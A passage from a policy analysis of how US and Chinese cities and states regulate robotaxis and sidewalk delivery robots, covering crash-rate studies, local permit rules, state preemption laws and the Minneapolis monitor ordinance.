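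Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The DMV has no authority in Arizona, Florida or Texas. But cars in those states presumably used much the same software, and Waymo would have found it awkward to tell passengers in Phoenix that a system was safe when California had just called it a hazard. A restriction by one large state can therefore have some of the effect of a national rule. California's restriction was also narrow, since Waymo could still drive on ordinary streets, where its safety record is best.

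### What the crash comparisons show

The strongest argument against giving cities a veto comes from Waymo's crash record. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) measured the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars against those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The study appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo employees wrote it, and Waymo funded it.

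The researchers compared Waymo's cars with human-driven passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same counties. They estimated the human crash rate from police reports and traffic counts, and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drove most. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). They also had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, but this estimate is less certain because Waymo had so few of them.

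A company's study of its own product deserves extra scrutiny, but outsiders can check much of Waymo's crash data because companies must report crashes to NHTSA. The crash rate for human drivers depends more on judgment. The researchers raised it using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. This correction makes Waymo look better, but it is too small to explain the result. An 82% reduction with the correction would still be about 74% without it.

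Another objection is that the average human driver has an older car than Waymo's. Researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re addressed this in a 2024 study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, many of which can brake automatically. Waymo also helped conduct this study, but the human figures came from Swiss Re's records.

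Neither study can show how many deaths robotaxis prevent. Americans have slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles, so even an average human driver would probably have had no fatal crash in 56.7 million miles. The results are also weak evidence about freeway safety, because Waymo did not yet offer the public freeway rides when the researchers collected the data. They apply only to Waymo, and other companies' cars may not be as safe. Cruise also said its cars were safer than human drivers, and a new company could have a much worse record than either.

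According to Potter, Waymo now claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones. If human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, a fleet that drives two million miles a month would have about 1.4 a month instead of 8. The reduction is smaller if robotaxis add traffic. If half of the fleet's miles were extra, for example because cars drive empty between passengers, the fleet would replace only one million human miles and the four injury crashes expected in them. Its 1.4 crashes would still be 64% fewer. Even with fairly pessimistic assumptions, removing Waymo from San Francisco would probably lead to more injuries.

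### What an average per mile leaves out

Crash rates count collisions, so they would not include the ambulance's 40-minute wait during the blackout. If a patient had died because of the delay, Waymo's injury rate would have been the same. A robotaxi can reduce its risk of a crash by stopping whenever it is unsure, but this makes it more likely to block someone else. The city's complaints are compatible with Waymo's safety statistics because the two mostly concern different things.

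Averages also don't show whether cars fail together. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 stalls once every 100 days, the average is ten stalls a day, whether the cars stall independently or all at once. If they stall independently, the city has about ten stalled cars a day, scattered across its neighborhoods, and a crew that can clear 40 cars an hour would need about 15 minutes a day. If they all stall at once, the city has 99 days without stalls and then 1,000 stalled cars, which would take the same crew 25 hours to clear.

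Human drivers also cause gridlock, but robotaxis in a fleet run the same software and wait for a response from the same office. Sam Gebler, the president of the firefighters' union, told KQED that when a line of robotaxis forms and the first gets confused, "the rest turn into paperweights". A human driver can usually work out whose turn it is at an intersection where the traffic lights are out, and can back up when a firefighter shouts.

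A failure that stalls many robotaxis at once does more harm as fleets grow. By late 2025 Waymo was giving more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to CBS News. If robotaxis were a quarter of the traffic during an earthquake, such a failure could close most major streets. To prevent this, a regulator would need to test the fleet as a whole, for example by simulating a blackout and measuring how long cars wait for help. The 50,000 test miles the DMV requires would reveal little about this risk, since a company could complete them without encountering a power failure.

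Nobody has published a good estimate of the harm from blocked emergency vehicles. Cities could produce one by matching dispatch records with the locations of stalled robotaxis, then comparing response times with those for similar calls on the same streets. Without such an estimate, nobody can say exactly how much of Waymo's safety benefit these delays offset. Hindering three emergency vehicles in a day is serious, but a fleet that prevents several injury crashes every month can probably still do more good than harm. The better policy is to fix the delays without giving up the safer driving.

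### Whether the city's warnings led to state action

San Francisco warned the state about robotaxis blocking emergency crews before the state acted. The fire department was logging incidents in the first half of 2023, the governor signed AB 1777 in September 2024, and the law's rules on emergencies took effect in July 2026. The warning did not necessarily cause the state's actions, and the link is stronger for some of them than for others.

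The best evidence of the city's influence is AB 1777. Ting called the bill a direct response to incidents in San Francisco, including some in which cars impeded fire trucks or drove into crime scenes, according to the trucking magazine Land Line. These incidents would have attracted attention even if the city had kept quiet, but without the fire department's records, legislators would have had a few viral videos instead of a count, and they might have found it easier to treat each case as a fluke.

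The city probably also had some influence on the DMV's new rules. It commented on a draft in October 2024 and on later versions, and the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records that local transportation agencies attended a public hearing in San Francisco in June 2025. The final rules require data on stuck cars and miles driven, and they let the department restrict a company's fleet or area without suspending its permit. These provisions resemble what San Francisco wanted. However, other groups commented too, and the city published its five-stage proposal after the DMV had begun formal rulemaking. Researchers could learn more by comparing the drafts with each comment. For example, the DMV explains that it changed its definition of an emergency avoidance area after commenters complained that the draft went further than AB 1777.

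The blackout may have had a faster effect. In May 2026, two months after the supervisors' hearing, CPUC staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and approved its expansion only after it answered. The staff did not say whether the hearing had prompted the question, and the blackout alone would have been reason enough to ask.

There is less evidence that the city caused the two most forceful actions. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023, two days after San Francisco's motion but only one day after the collision with the fire truck. It suspended Cruise after the dragging of a pedestrian and the dispute over the video. The freeway order concerned state highways and the state's highway patrol, and the reasons the DMV gave did not include a complaint from San Francisco. In both cases, the department acted when it saw an immediate danger or had lost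 confidence in the company. It was much slower to respond to blocked streets, which were the city's main concern.

This suggests that cities should have more influence over how robotaxis behave in emergencies and at large events, where cities have better information than the state. It is a weaker reason to let them decide whether a company may operate at all. In August 2023 San Francisco would probably have refused both Cruise and Waymo, although Waymo later proved much safer than human drivers and Cruise did not. A staged permit like the one the city proposed in 2025 could have treated them differently, because Cruise would have had to qualify for each increase in its fleet while Waymo could have kept growing. The state could run such a system itself and still let the city's fire department report on whether a company was ready for the next stage.

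## How cities regulate delivery robots on sidewalks

Cities usually have more control over delivery robots than over robotaxis because delivery robots travel mainly on sidewalks, which American cities largely manage. Some cities allow hundreds of robots, while San Francisco wrote rules so strict that at first nobody applied for a permit. Comparing these approaches could show which rules work best, but cities have learned little from them so far because few collect and publish comparable data.

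### The robots and their remote staff

*Regulating sidewalk delivery robots as a disruptive new urban technology* (Kovacic, Marvin and While, 2023) describes a typical delivery robot as a wheeled box about 70 cm long and 60 cm high. It weighs around 23 kg (50 pounds), carries about 10 kg of goods and travels at a walking pace, up to 6 km/h (3.7 mph). It navigates with cameras, ultrasonic sensors and GPS, and the customer unlocks it with a phone.

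Companies differ in how closely they supervise their robots. WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026) reports that in Chicago, Coco Robotics has a person remotely monitor each robot at all times, while Serve Robotics' robots mostly drive themselves and staff step in when necessary.

Remote operators can also cause accidents. In March 2026, a Coco robot smashed the glass of a Chicago bus shelter. The company said in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) that the robot's sensors had trouble detecting the glass in dim light and that a remote operator chose to drive through the shelter to get around a post. Two days earlier, a Serve robot had broken another shelter after three of its sensors failed at once. Serve then reprogrammed its robots to slow down near bus shelters, and Coco told its operators never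 to drive through one.

### Who benefits and who has to move aside

Restaurants and delivery apps hope robots will make deliveries cheaper. Much of the saving would come from paying fewer couriers, although the companies also hire people to maintain and supervise the robots. CBS News reported that Chicago wanted to learn whether robots could "safely replace vehicle trips without inconveniencing other sidewalk users".

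Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, says every robot trip means one less car trip. That is true only if every order would otherwise have come by car. If, out of 100 robot deliveries, 50 replace car trips, 30 replace bicycle trips and 20 are orders that customers would not have placed without the robots, then the robots remove 50 car trips from the road and add 100 robot trips to the sidewalk.

Sidewalk robots can cause the most difficulty for people with disabilities. Most pedestrians can step around a stopped robot, but a wheelchair user who finds one on a curb ramp may have to wait or turn back. Coco argues that robots can also improve access. The company used its maps of a Los Angeles neighborhood with 14-inch curbs and missing ramps to identify three places where the city should add ramps (Fortune, 2026). But according to Hot 105's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*,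 an operator currently has no way to pay directly for a ramp, so the maps help only if the city funds the work.

### San Francisco and Palo Alto

Kovacic and colleagues interviewed officials and companies in the San Francisco Bay Area in late 2018. They distinguish prohibitive, permissive and collaborative regulation, and say San Francisco had tried or considered all three.

In 2017, San Francisco supervisor Norman Yee proposed banning delivery robots from sidewalks. One of his aides had read about a robot on a blog and found that the public works department, the transportation agency, the police and the local supervisor all knew nothing about it. Some of Yee's colleagues worried that a ban would drive away new technology. In December the supervisors voted instead to allow testing with permits, for at most three robots per company and nine in the whole city.

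The detailed rules, issued in 2018, set a speed limit of 3 mph and required a human operator within 30 feet of each robot. Kovacic and colleagues call the rules permissive because they made testing legal, but no company applied at first. The delivery company Postmates later obtained a permit but did not deploy robots in the city, and neither did Marble or Starship, two other interested companies. The 30-foot rule was probably a major obstacle, since a company that has to send a worker with every robot could have the worker carry the food instead. The rules protected pedestrians, but the city learned almost nothing from them about how the robots behave.

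Palo Alto, a quieter city with wider sidewalks, was more welcoming. At the request of Starship, an Estonian company, the city agreed to permits that lasted more than a year, a larger testing area and a top speed of 5 mph instead of 2.4. Operators had to carry $2 million to $4 million in insurance and report serious collisions within 24 hours. Kovacic and colleagues found that California cities borrowed heavily from early rules that were based on Starship's robots and may not suit other designs.

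San Francisco's collaborative phase began with a working group of companies, academics, disability advocates and city staff. In January 2019 the group proposed that the city and a company agree on how to judge a new technology before testing it in a small pilot. The city would then decide whether to allow wider use. Kovacic and colleagues praise the attempt but point out that residents would get a say only after a company had designed its product. A company that disliked the process could also go to a more permissive city.

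### What a Los Angeles permit requires

Los Angeles has allowed much larger fleets than San Francisco did. LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021) required companies to get a yearly permit from the city's transportation department:

| | San Francisco, 2018 | Los Angeles, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of robots | 3 per company, 9 citywide | 75 per company in each of three neighborhood areas, with room to expand |
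| Speed on sidewalks | 3 mph | 5 mph |
| Supervision | Operator within 30 feet | Remote operators allowed |
| Area | Designated zones, at first only industrial ones | Areas named in the permit, with special limits where the city wants them |
| Data | Test data, incidents and businesses served | Deliveries, distances, routes, collisions, vandalism and hacking |

Los Angeles limited delivery robots to 100 pounds and barred them from stopping on curb ramps, at corners, in crosswalks or at bus stops. Companies had two hours to remove a badly parked or broken robot after the city reported it. Each robot needed a sign in raised letters and Braille so that a blind person could identify it and complain. Companies also had to respond to complaints made through the city's 311 line. If they did not, the city could shrink their fleets or revoke their permits.

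The permit cost $10,000 a year for up to 50 robots and $20,000 for more. That came to $200 per robot for a company with 50 robots and $2,000 per robot for a company with five. A fee per robot would be fairer to small companies, although the city probably does much of the same paperwork for a small fleet as for a large one. Companies also needed at least $1 million in general liability insurance, another $1 million in umbrella coverage, and a bond of $100 per robot that the city could use to remove abandoned robots.

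### Chicago's pilot and its wards

Chicago allows delivery robots under a pilot program that its council approved in 2022. The city's business department would license companies and manage the program with the transportation department (Chicago Mayor's Press Office, 2022). Coco started service in late 2024 and Serve in September 2025. By spring 2026, the two companies had about 100 robots in the city.

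The companies operate under "emerging business permits", which Chicago created for businesses that no ordinary license covers. These permits last two years and are meant to be non-renewable, according to *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit* (McDevitt, 2025). But Chicago City Council's *Summary of Reports of the Committee on License and Consumer Protection* (2025) lists an ordinance to renew Coco's permit. The business department said the company and the city needed more time to find out whether the business was viable.

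The same ordinance proposed letting the robots carry third-party advertising, which Los Angeles prohibited in its 2021 rules. Advertising could make deliveries cheaper, but it also gives a company a reason to keep robots on crowded sidewalks when they have nothing to deliver.

The pilot cannot continue past May 2027 unless the companies win a council vote. This end date helps critics of the robots, who would otherwise have to win a vote to remove them.

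Individual council members, called aldermen, can also limit the program. In early 2026, Coco and Serve wanted to expand throughout the 1st Ward. Alderman Daniel La Spata held a public meeting and surveyed residents, and 83.7% of those who replied strongly disagreed with the plan. People who dislike the robots may have been more likely to reply, so the figure may not represent all residents. La Spata blocked the expansion but let Coco keep its existing service in part of the ward. Hoodline's *Chicago Alderman Blocks Delivery Robot Expansion After Backlash* (2026) attributes aldermen's leverage to the council's oversight of the permits.

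A hold like this lets a ward with narrow sidewalks refuse robots that might work well elsewhere. But ward boundaries have little to do with sidewalk width, and a restaurant may no longer be able to send robots to customers across the street. A citywide rule based on sidewalk width and foot traffic would fit the problem better.

### Glendale's moratorium

Glendale, a city next to Los Angeles, had no rules for delivery robots when Serve began operating there in January 2025. More than a year later, some council members still did not know how many robots there were or who ran them, according to Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots*. One member had seen a robot with a missing wheel blocking an accessible ramp. In spring 2026 the council voted 3–2 to halt the robots while it worked out rules.

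Supporters of the moratorium also worried about injuries and delivery workers' jobs. Opponents thought the robots could reduce traffic and delivery costs and bring in license fees. Mayor Ara Najarian, who voted against the moratorium, called it "a knee-jerk reaction" and suggested studying the robots first.

A moratorium gives officials time, but it also removes the robots they want to study. Serve moved its Glendale robots to nearby parts of Los Angeles. Glendale could instead have required the company to register its fleet and share its records while the council wrote permanent rules. The council would have gotten answers to its basic questions without stopping service, though residents would have had to put up with blocked ramps in the meantime.

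### State laws since 2017

Virginia passed the first state law on delivery robots in 2017. Its sponsors drafted it with Starship, whose robots met the 50-pound limit that excluded Marble's heavier one. Other states soon passed similar laws, often with higher limits. These are some of the limits as legislators first passed them:

| State | Year | Maximum weight without cargo | Top speed on sidewalks |
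|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 2017 | 50 pounds | 10 mph |
| Idaho, Wisconsin and Florida | 2017 | 80 pounds | 10 mph |
| Washington | 2019 | 120 pounds | 6 mph |
| Pennsylvania | 2020 | 550 pounds | 12 mph |

The differences matter because a moving robot's energy increases with its weight and with the square of its speed. A robot at Pennsylvania's limits has about 32 times the energy of one at Los Angeles's 2021 limits of 100 pounds and 5 mph, so it could do much more damage if its brakes failed. Pennsylvania's limits allow large cargo robots like those FedEx was developing at the time.

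Several state laws, including Pennsylvania's and Florida's, treat a delivery robot much like a pedestrian. The robot may use sidewalks and crosswalks but generally must yield to pedestrians. Without such a law, a city could argue that the robot is a motor vehicle and does not belong on the sidewalk.

States differ in how much power they leave cities to regulate delivery robots. Virginia's original law let cities set a lower speed limit or ban the robots. A 2019 Texas law lets cities regulate them only in ways consistent with state rules. Florida bars local rules on robotaxis, but its 2017 law allowing delivery robots on sidewalks let cities and counties adopt safety rules for them. In November 2026, Miami-Dade County was considering limits on the robots' speed, where they can operate and how long they can idle (Cabrera, 2026, *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade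 County*).

A state law can spare companies from negotiating with every city. A state can reasonably set one weight limit for all its cities, but whether a sidewalk has room for a robot depends on the street. It would probably be best for states to regulate weight, brakes and insurance, and for cities to decide where and when the robots run.

### Injuries, blocked sidewalks and miles driven

Coco and Serve reported only a handful of safety incidents in Chicago in 2025, when their robots traveled nearly 30,000 miles on sidewalks, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. In one case, a man said he tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and needed stitches. Serve said the man had walked away without visible marks, but it later processed a claim. In other incidents, three robots ended up flipped over, and Coco recovered a robot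 from a canal, according to city records.

This record is too short to show how dangerous the robots are. If the man's injury was the only one that year, the rate was one per 30,000 miles. But with a single injury, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 5,400 miles to one per 1.2 million (a 95% confidence interval). Coco has a longer record across all its cities. It said in March 2026 that its robots had traveled more than a million miles before one hit a structure like the bus shelter. That figure comes from the company and does not include collisions with people.

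Residents have reported far more problems than the companies have. Josh Robertson, who lives on Chicago's North Side, started a petition to pause the program and invited people to describe incidents. The petition had collected more than 350 incident reports by December 8, 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025), and more than 1,000 by May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The reports include blocked sidewalks and collisions with people, pets and cyclists, according to Robertson in ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions*.

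If the first 350 reports were all accurate and described separate incidents, there was one problem for every 86 miles the robots traveled in 2025. Nobody seems to have verified the reports, and some may describe the same incident, but most people who step around a robot never report it. The two counts also measure different things, since a robot that makes a wheelchair user turn back has caused a serious problem, but the company may have no injury or collision to report.

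Chicago added a category for delivery robots to its 311 system in December 2025, a year after Coco started operating there. This should give the city a more reliable count of complaints, but not for the first year. The count will also depend on how many people know about the category.

Delivery robots can cause injuries without hitting anyone, and a city that counts only the people robots hit would miss those injuries. In October 2026 a Starship robot in Tallinn, Estonia, entered a crosswalk against a red light. A city bus braked sharply and hit it, and standing passengers fell. The transit company said up to nine people were hurt, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Starship blamed the robot's mistake on the lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the position of the signals, and kept its robots away from the junction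 while it investigated.

Lawsuits reveal other cases, often much later. In July 2026, KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* reported on a parking attendant who says a Starship robot knocked her down at Arizona State University in 2023. Lawsuits can also allege privacy violations, which a company's mileage and injury counts would not reveal. In October 2026, two lawsuits accused Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric information in Chicago, as reported in CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*.

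### Whether different rules have produced useful comparisons

There is more evidence that city rules put different burdens on delivery robot companies than that they produce useful comparisons. A company has faced a 3 mph limit in San Francisco and a 5 mph limit in Los Angeles, along with different requirements for insurance, supervision and data. Nobody has published a comparison showing that the slower limit prevents injuries or that the faster one is safe enough, though people who favor local regulation expect cities to learn from each other's experiments.

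San Francisco's rules could not produce a comparison because hardly any robots operated under them. Glendale's moratorium created a similar problem. Palo Alto's increase from 2.4 to 5 mph could have been a useful test if the city had recorded collisions and miles traveled at both speeds. The companies learned from the bus shelter crashes themselves, not from differences between cities' rules.

Chicago's pilot has come closest to an experiment, since it has a fixed end date, monthly company reports and robots in some neighborhoods but not others. In 2022 a city official expected an assessment midway through the pilot, according to Grocery Dive. Yet in March 2026 Robertson was still asking the city to release data on safety and accessibility. If the council votes on the program in 2027 without this information, aldermen will have to rely on the companies' claims and residents' complaints, much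 as they could have without a pilot.

Los Angeles's rules required better data, including the distance and route of every delivery. But the city treats data on individual robots as confidential, partly to protect privacy. It could still publish totals for each neighborhood, such as miles traveled, collisions, and complaints about blocked ramps.

### What a city would need to measure

To compare two speed limits, a city would first need to count incidents the same way under both. It should record injuries, collisions, blocked ramps and sudden stops by other road users, along with the miles robots travel and the minutes they stand still. It would also need to know how wide the sidewalks are and how many people use them, because a robot will meet more pedestrians in a mile downtown than in a mile of quiet suburb.

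Injuries are too rare for one small program to compare injury rates at different speed limits. If robots injured one person per 30,000 miles at 5 mph, and a 3 mph limit halved that rate, a city could expect about 20 injuries at 5 mph and 10 at 3 mph after 600,000 miles at each speed. That difference could still be due to chance. At their 2025 pace, Chicago's robots would take 40 years to travel that far, although the fleet has grown since. Cities would have to combine their records, which is possible only if they define an injury the same way. Aidan Carickhoff, a personal injury lawyer, suggested to The Philadelphia Inquirer that the federal government could help oversee the technology. A shared incident database would be a useful first step.

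Robots probably block curb ramps often enough for a single city to compare two rules. If robots block a ramp once every 100 miles under one rule and once every 200 miles under another, 30,000 miles under each rule would produce about 300 blockages under the first and 150 under the second. A difference that large would almost certainly not be due to chance. The city could match robots' stops to a map of its ramps, but GPS can be off by several meters, so it should also send observers, including wheelchair users, to check a sample of streets.

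The city could make the comparison fair by pairing similar neighborhoods, randomly choosing one in each pair for the stricter rule, and swapping the rules within each pair after three months. Los Angeles's permits already let officials set different limits in different zones. To find out about traffic, the city could ask delivery apps how couriers carried similar orders before the robots arrived and how many customers began ordering more often afterward.

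## When state and national law overrides city rules

States have been less willing to share power with cities over robotaxis than over delivery robots. Texas and Florida bar cities from regulating driverless cars, and in Minnesota it is unclear what a city may do. Congress has left most city rules alone so far, but several bills would change that. How much a city can still do depends largely on a law's exact wording, though even a strict law usually leaves it some control over its traffic, land and purchases.

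### Texas's ban on local rules

Texas passed its first law on driverless cars in 2017. The original wording, in the Texas Transportation Code's *Subchapter and Department Govern Exclusively* (2019), stopped both cities and state agencies from imposing "a franchise or other regulation related to the operation" of a driverless vehicle. A franchise is a city's permission to run a business on its streets, such as a taxi service. This is the simplest form of express preemption. The state required little more than insurance, a recording device and the ability to obey traffic laws.

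In 2025, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* relaxed the ban for state agencies but not for cities. A state agency may now regulate driverless vehicles as long as it does not discriminate against them. A company that carries passengers or goods without a human driver needs authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. It must also give the state police a plan for how emergency crews can contact its staff and tow its vehicles. The department must approve any application that meets the requirements, which are mostly the company's own written assurances. The statute does not require test results or consultation with cities.

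The department can suspend an authorization immediately if a company fails to update its paperwork. But if a car is unsafe, the department must first give the company notice and a reasonable time to fix the problem. It can start this process only if the car has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. A car that blocks a bus for an hour would not meet that test, and one that delays a fire engine might not.

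Local police in Texas can still enforce traffic law, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, and the citation for a driverless car goes to its owner or the authorized company. This gives Austin more enforcement power than San Francisco, whose officers can issue only notices that carry no fine.

Enforcing traffic laws after the fact has limits. In fall 2025, Austin's school district counted at least 19 cases in which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children board and leave the buses, but Waymo refused, and the district could not force it to comply. Federal regulators were already investigating similar incidents, and Waymo recalled its software that December.

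The Texas statute does not mention zoning, airports or city contracts. It probably does not override a zoning rule for a charging depot, because that rule governs land use and not the operation of a car. Whether it overrides an airport permit is less certain, because the permit controls where cars operate. Florida's law explicitly covers airports. It bars local taxes, fees and other requirements for driverless vehicles, but lets airports and seaports charge fees consistent with what similar services pay.

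### Minnesota's unsettled law

Minnesota has no statute on driverless cars, and officials disagree about what that means. The state's transportation department says the law neither prohibits nor specifically authorizes testing, according to Axios' *Debate over driverless cars heats up at Minnesota's Capitol* (2026). But Brad Tabke, a Democrat who co-chairs the House transportation committee, says it does not allow driverless cars, according to CBS News' *Waymo's future in Twin Cities uncertain* (2026). Minneapolis does not need a rule to keep them out if Tabke is right, but it may be able to set conditions if the department is.

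Minneapolis has a reasonable legal case. Minnesota law requires cities that license taxis and similar vehicles to regulate driver qualifications, insurance, vehicle safety and inspections, and the city could argue that a robotaxi is a taxi. A company could reply that a law about driver qualifications was written for vehicles with drivers, and that the state traffic code bars conflicting local rules. But in 2020 the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the city's minimum wage, which was higher than the state's, because an employer could obey both laws by paying the higher wage. Likewise, a robotaxi company could follow a city rule without breaking state law if state law doesn't address the subject.

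In spring 2026, legislators considered several bills that would have settled the question. One of them, House File 3513, would have let companies operate driverless cars with the transportation department's authorization. According to Burress's *Bill Summary H.F. 3513* (2026), section 17 would have barred local requirements, licenses, permits and fees, except at airports.

Minneapolis opposed that section. In a letter to the committee, Huser (2026), who represents the city at the legislature, argued that robotaxi companies provide much the same service as taxis and should be subject to similar local authority. The League of Minnesota Cities (2026), which has 842 member cities, supported a state framework but objected to the preemption. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, defended the bill in *Minnesota House File 3513 strikes an appropriate balance on autonomous vehicle regulation*,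 arguing that a statewide rule against discrimination would preserve traditional local powers. This is true of speed limits that apply to every car, but cities also traditionally license taxis, and the bill would have stopped them from licensing robotaxis.

Senator Scott Dibble's bill, Senate File 4168, took the opposite approach. According to the advocacy group Our Streets, it would have explicitly preserved cities' power to regulate robotaxi networks, require permits and charge fees. It would also have required $10 million in insurance instead of $1 million, and independent proof that a car could handle snow and ice before it drove without a human driver. Another measure would have banned driverless cars until an advisory board had studied them, according to Mass Transit's *Bill to smooth arrival of Waymo, other self-driving vehicles*. None of these proposals became law that session.

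### The Minneapolis monitor ordinance

The Minneapolis council then wrote its own ordinance, which required every driverless rideshare vehicle to carry a human monitor who had a driver's license and earned at least the minimum wage. The rule would have taken effect in October 2027, which supporters thought would give the city time to study the cars, according to MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026). Supporters were mainly concerned about the jobs of thousands of rideshare drivers.

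The council passed the ordinance on October 1, 2026. Mayor Jacob Frey explained his veto on television the next day (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). Frey supported safety rules but thought the monitor requirement would keep companies out, and he wanted the state to take the lead. MPR News reported that his spokesperson called the ordinance "a bait for the state to come in and pre-empt us".

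The first objection is largely correct. If a monitor earned $16 an hour and the car made two trips an hour, wages alone would add $8 to the cost of each trip. A car that ran 20 hours a day would need nearly $117,000 a year in monitors' wages. Waymo could still have operated legally, but it would have had little reason to, because removing the driver would have saved little or nothing.

Frey's fear of preemption also had a precedent. In March 2024 the council overrode his veto of an ordinance setting minimum pay for Uber and Lyft drivers. Both companies threatened to leave, and about two months later the legislature set lower statewide rates and barred cities from setting their own. But vetoing the monitor rule did not remove the risk. Legislators had proposed to preempt local robotaxi rules months before the council voted, and they can do so again whether or not Minneapolis has a rule.

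On October 15 the council failed to override the veto. The vote was 7–5 in favor, two short of the nine votes needed, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. Council member Robin Wonsley promised to keep working on regulation. That same week, St. Paul's council adopted its proposal for a study of safety, data sharing and worker protections, MPR News reported. A study cannot conflict with state law, and it could give legislators findings to use in 2027.

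### San Diego, Boston and New York

San Diego's council unanimously passed its resolution on September 14, one month after California approved Waymo's expansion to the city. Trevellyan (2026), in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, links the vote to recent cases in which robotaxis impeded first responders. The resolution has no legal force. The state legislature would have to change the law, and in 2024 it rejected Senate Bill 915, which would have given cities much of what San Diego wants.

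Boston's position is closer to Minneapolis's, since Massachusetts neither explicitly bans local rules, as Texas does, nor has a full permit system, as California does. In 2025, members of Boston's council proposed requiring a human safety operator in commercial driverless cars and a study of the cars' effects before any service began. The state backed the city's earlier memorandum on testing, but the council would take a greater legal risk by acting without the state's support.

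New York City has more protection because state law has long required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, and the state's testing exception requires a licensed person in the driver's seat. The city also requires its own testing permit. In August 2025 it let Waymo test up to eight cars in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn, with a specialist at the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited robotaxi service elsewhere in the state, but she withdrew the proposal in February because it lacked support in the legislature. New York City has fewer robotaxis than San Francisco mainly because of state rules, not its own home-rule powers. If the state allowed driverless service in the city, the city's testing permit might not be enough to stop it.

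### Licensing in Shenzhen and Beijing

Some Chinese cities already have the kind of power that San Diego wants. In 1992 China's national legislature authorized Shenzhen, a special economic zone, to make its own regulations, which can depart from national law. National traffic law was written for cars with drivers, which made it hard to put a fully driverless car into ordinary use. Shenzhen used its power to adopt a regulation on driverless cars that took effect in August 2022.

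A Shenzhen regulation allows driverless cars with official approval and a registration to use roads that the city's traffic police designate. If a driverless car is at fault in a crash, its owner or operator compensates the victim and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

Under Beijing's regulation, which took effect in April 2025, companies progress from road tests to demonstrations and then to pilots, much as they would under San Francisco's five-stage proposal. National ministries also created a pilot program in November 2023. Carmakers and fleet operators apply to it jointly with the city where they plan to operate.

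The comparison with China shows that a national government can let cities license driverless cars without preventing companies from growing. Pony.ai, for example, has operated in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen under local permits. The comparison is weaker evidence for giving American cities a veto, because Chinese cities have less reason to refuse a company. They compete to attract the industry and follow national policy, and their residents cannot vote out a mayor over problems such as a blocked ambulance.

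### Four city rules under different state laws

Suppose an American city wants to adopt four rules for robotaxis: a human monitor in each car, a cap of 200 cars, a fee of 50 cents for each pickup at a busy curb, and a monthly report on stalled cars. These are the likely results:

| Rule | Express ban, as in Texas | State permits, as in California | No specific law, as in Minnesota | State minimum, as in Dibble's bill |
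|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human monitor | Invalid | Invalid | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Fleet cap | Invalid | Invalid | Valid if the city can license robotaxis as taxis | Probably valid |
| Curb fee | Valid only as part of a general charge | Valid if general or authorized by the state | Probably valid if it only covers the city's costs | Valid |
| Monthly report | Invalid unless the company agrees to it | Probably invalid unless the company agrees to it | Valid if the city can license robotaxis as taxis | Valid |

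The requirement for a human monitor is the city rule most vulnerable to being overridden. Texas expressly allows driverless cars to operate without a human inside, so the rule would be invalid there even without the ban on local regulation. In California, the rule would take back permission the state has already given. Even Dibble's bill leaves some doubt, because a company that had passed the state's safety test could argue that a city cannot require a human once the state has decided the car does not need one.

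A city cap on driverless cars partly reverses the state's decision to let the company operate, even though it does not change how the cars drive. A curb fee is more likely to survive state preemption if every commercial vehicle that uses the curb pays it, because then it is an ordinary parking rule. A state can also authorize a special charge. California, for example, let San Francisco ask its voters for a tax on ride-hail and driverless trips, and they approved it in 2019.

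A reporting duty imposes little burden, but it still counts as regulation. A city that cannot impose one could ask for the same data when a company wants something from the city, such as access to an airport or a reserved pickup area. The report would then be a contract term, although a court might still treat it as regulation if the company could not use public streets without signing.

The US Supreme Court limited this approach in a 2013 case about the Port of Los Angeles. The port had required trucking companies to sign an agreement on parking and signs, with criminal penalties for terminals that admitted trucks from companies that hadn't signed. The court unanimously held that the requirements had the force of law and that federal law preempted them. A city that wants to rely on its proprietary power should therefore enforce an agreement as a private landlord would, by withholding the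 benefit or suing for breach.

### The existing federal vehicle law

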